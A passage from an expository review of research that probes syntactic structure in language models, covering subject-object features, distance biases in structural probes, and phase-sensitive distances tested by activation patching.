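Hanna and Mueller then confirmed that the model uses the syntactic features. When they switched on features for subjects, switched off features for objects, and adjusted those for clause endings, the model gave *was* a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of this type. At least in this small model, the probe relies partly on information that affects the model's next-word predictions, although more than half of the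 features important to the model in layers 3 and 4 were not important to the probe.

The probe also gave some probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where it worked poorly. Hanna and Mueller interpret this as evidence that the model represents both at once. The probabilities are weak support for that, because the probe also gave some probability to the wrong reading in sentences with only one reading. The parser also has to add the next word if the sentence continues *the bill that*, even when *bill* is an object. The features are better support, since more than half of those for each reading were active in the ambiguous sentences.

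Whether a model uses its syntactic features also depends on the task. Gemma 2 2B answered 71% to 83% of comprehension questions about such sentences correctly, but the features behind its answers barely overlapped with those behind its next-word predictions. Changing the syntactic features hardly affected its answers.

### Nearby words look connected

Structural probes also make systematic mistakes, which complicates both correlations and edits. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Polar probes also use angles between vectors to represent the type and direction of each relation. On ordinary English text, both kinds of probe missed more edges when the two words were further apart or when the head word was deeper in the tree. At a depth of 10, they did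 no better than distances between the raw embeddings. Word predictability made little difference.

Long sentences tend to have both deep trees and distant words, so Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary these properties more independently:

| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Adverbs as filler | *The mouse quickly and silently moves* |
| Prepositional phrases | *The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves* |
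| Center embedding | *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves* |
| Right branching | *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves* |

Adverbs separate a subject from its verb without adding another noun that the probe could mistake for the subject. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb edge by about 40 percentage points. The test of depth used the innermost subject and verb in center-embedded sentences, such as *fox* and *protects*, which are always adjacent. Accuracy fell as more clauses surrounded them. Distance seems to matter more than depth, however. Within a single center-embedded sentence, the deeper inner pairs were easier than the outer ones because their words were closer together.

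The polar probe made errors even when a sentence had only one prepositional phrase. In sentences like *The keys to the cabinet are big*, it tended to link the verb to both *keys* and *cabinet*. A tree has a fixed number of edges, so the false edge displaces a true one, here the edge between *cabinet* and *to*. BERT-large had a milder version of this problem.

The probe did worse when the two nouns had the same number, as in *the key to the cabinet*, than when they differed in number. Language models tend to make fewer agreement errors when the numbers match, because both nouns take the same verb form. Combining the two kinds of sentence could therefore hide a link between probe accuracy and model accuracy, or even reverse it.

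Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most edges in the training data join adjacent words, which may bias the probe toward short edges. The model may encode syntax nonlinearly, in a way that a linear probe distorts, or it may get the structure wrong. The last explanation is plausible for sentences with three levels of center embedding, which people also struggle to understand, but less plausible for *The mouse quickly and silently moves*.

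Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored 42 grammatical relations separately in five models, including GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In BERT-base, three properties accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between relations: the typical distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and the diversity of the head words. With the other two held constant, doubling the typical distance lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Results were similar in the other models.

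A relation's frequency mattered less. Two relations that are about equally common in the test data had very different results. Probes were very good at linking a passive verb to its auxiliary, but did worst at linking a main verb to the verb of an adverbial clause, such as *burned* and *forgot* in *the cookies burned because I forgot them*. Distance also did not reduce accuracy for every relation. In sentences like *I think he needs cookies*, accuracy on the edge between *think* and *needs* hardly changed as the words moved farther apart.

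Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diverse head words as a limit on how abstractly models represent syntax. The effect could also come from a limit of the probe, which has to fit every kind of head word with one matrix. They acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that models use the encoding that structural probes detect.

These biases can also cause false negatives in causal probing. When an edit to a long-distance relation has no effect, the probe may have failed to represent the relation.

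### Structure that dependency trees leave out

A probe trained on dependency trees may also pick up grammatical structure that those trees don't record. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for phases, a concept from Noam Chomsky's minimalist syntax. In this theory, the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases, and later operations can't access most of a phase's contents once it is complete. Full clauses and certain verb phrases are phases. Universal Dependencies, the standard scheme for dependency trees, doesn't mark phases.

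Chen and Chin used questions whose phases differ while the relevant tree distances stay the same:

| Question | Phase boundaries crossed by *what* | Tree distance, *what* to *him/he* | Tree distance, *him/he* to *eat/ate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What did she see him eat?* | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *What did she expect him to eat?* | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *What did she think he ate?* | 3 | 2 | 1 |

One study trained structural probes on 13 autoregressive models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It then applied the probes to 1,000 sets of three questions. A probe that measured only tree distance would give the same results for all three questions in a set.

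Instead, *what* was furthest from the lower subject in the *think* question in all 13 models, as the number of phase boundaries predicts. More surprisingly, the distance between the lower subject and its verb was shorter in the *think* question than in the *see* question, and longer in the *expect* question, at most layers of every model. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, on a baseline of about 2 to 3.

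Phase theory is about grammatical operations, not distances between vectors, so it can explain this only with an extra assumption. Chen and Chin assume that models represent words closer together when they are in the same phase. In both the *expect* and *think* questions, a phase boundary separates the subject from the verb. In the *think* question, the two words also share a full clause, so the explanation requires that sharing the clause reduce the distance more than the boundary increases it. Chen and Chin call this one possible account.

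Each half of the result has a simpler explanation. The word *to* separates *him* from *eat*, and structural probes are sensitive to word distance. *He ate* is an ordinary subject with a tensed verb, which could bring the two words closer even if phases play no role.

As one check, Chen and Chin used the same verb in both questions, comparing *What did she expect he ate?* with *What did she expect him to eat?* The distance was again longer in the second question in all 13 models, so the main verb's meaning can't explain the difference, but *to* or the tensed verb still could. The distance in the first question also stopped being reliably shorter than in the *see* question, and in four models it was typically slightly longer.

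### Patching the main verb

Activation patching was a better test because it left the words of the sentence unchanged. Chen and Chin ran a model on the *expect* question, replaced the embedding of *expect* in an early layer with that of a verb such as *think* from the matching question, and measured the probe's distances in later layers. If the verb determines the phases, the patch should move *what* away from *him* and bring *him* closer to *eat*. Patching *expect* into the *think* question should do the reverse.

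All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. If each direction were random, a model would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four predictions, so we would expect fewer than one model to do so. Replacing a verb with another of the same type, such as *think* with *believe*, mostly had much smaller effects, with no consistent direction. In two models, both changes for *what* went opposite to the predictions, and in three others, one of the changes for the subject and verb did. Chen and Chin have no principled explanation for why these models differ.

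The patch rules out *to* and the tensed verb as causes of the change, since the words after the main verb stayed the same. But phases may not be the explanation, because a model that only represents whether a verb takes a full clause or an infinitive might show the same pattern. The outcome was also measured with a probe. The experiment shows that information about the main verb changes later embeddings in a structured way, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the model's predictions depend on that structure.

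They also object to reporting only the layer with the largest effect, which they call "opportunistic". In a model with 32 layers, if there were no real effect and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 81%. The best layer can also differ between measurements. In all 13 models, the *think* and *expect* questions had their largest effects on the distance from *what* at different layers.

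Chen and Chin instead correct for the number of tests and report the share of layers with a significant effect in the predicted direction. For the distance between *what* and the subject in the *think* question, the median share across models was 94%, and the lowest was 63%. Their patching results are more selective, because they took the largest significant change among three neighboring layers. They chose those layers by the size of the effect before patching, which avoids picking them to suit the patching result, but taking the largest of three values still tends to exaggerate the change. The eightfold increase in GPT-2 also comes from the best layer, so it overstates the effect of an edit at a typical layer.
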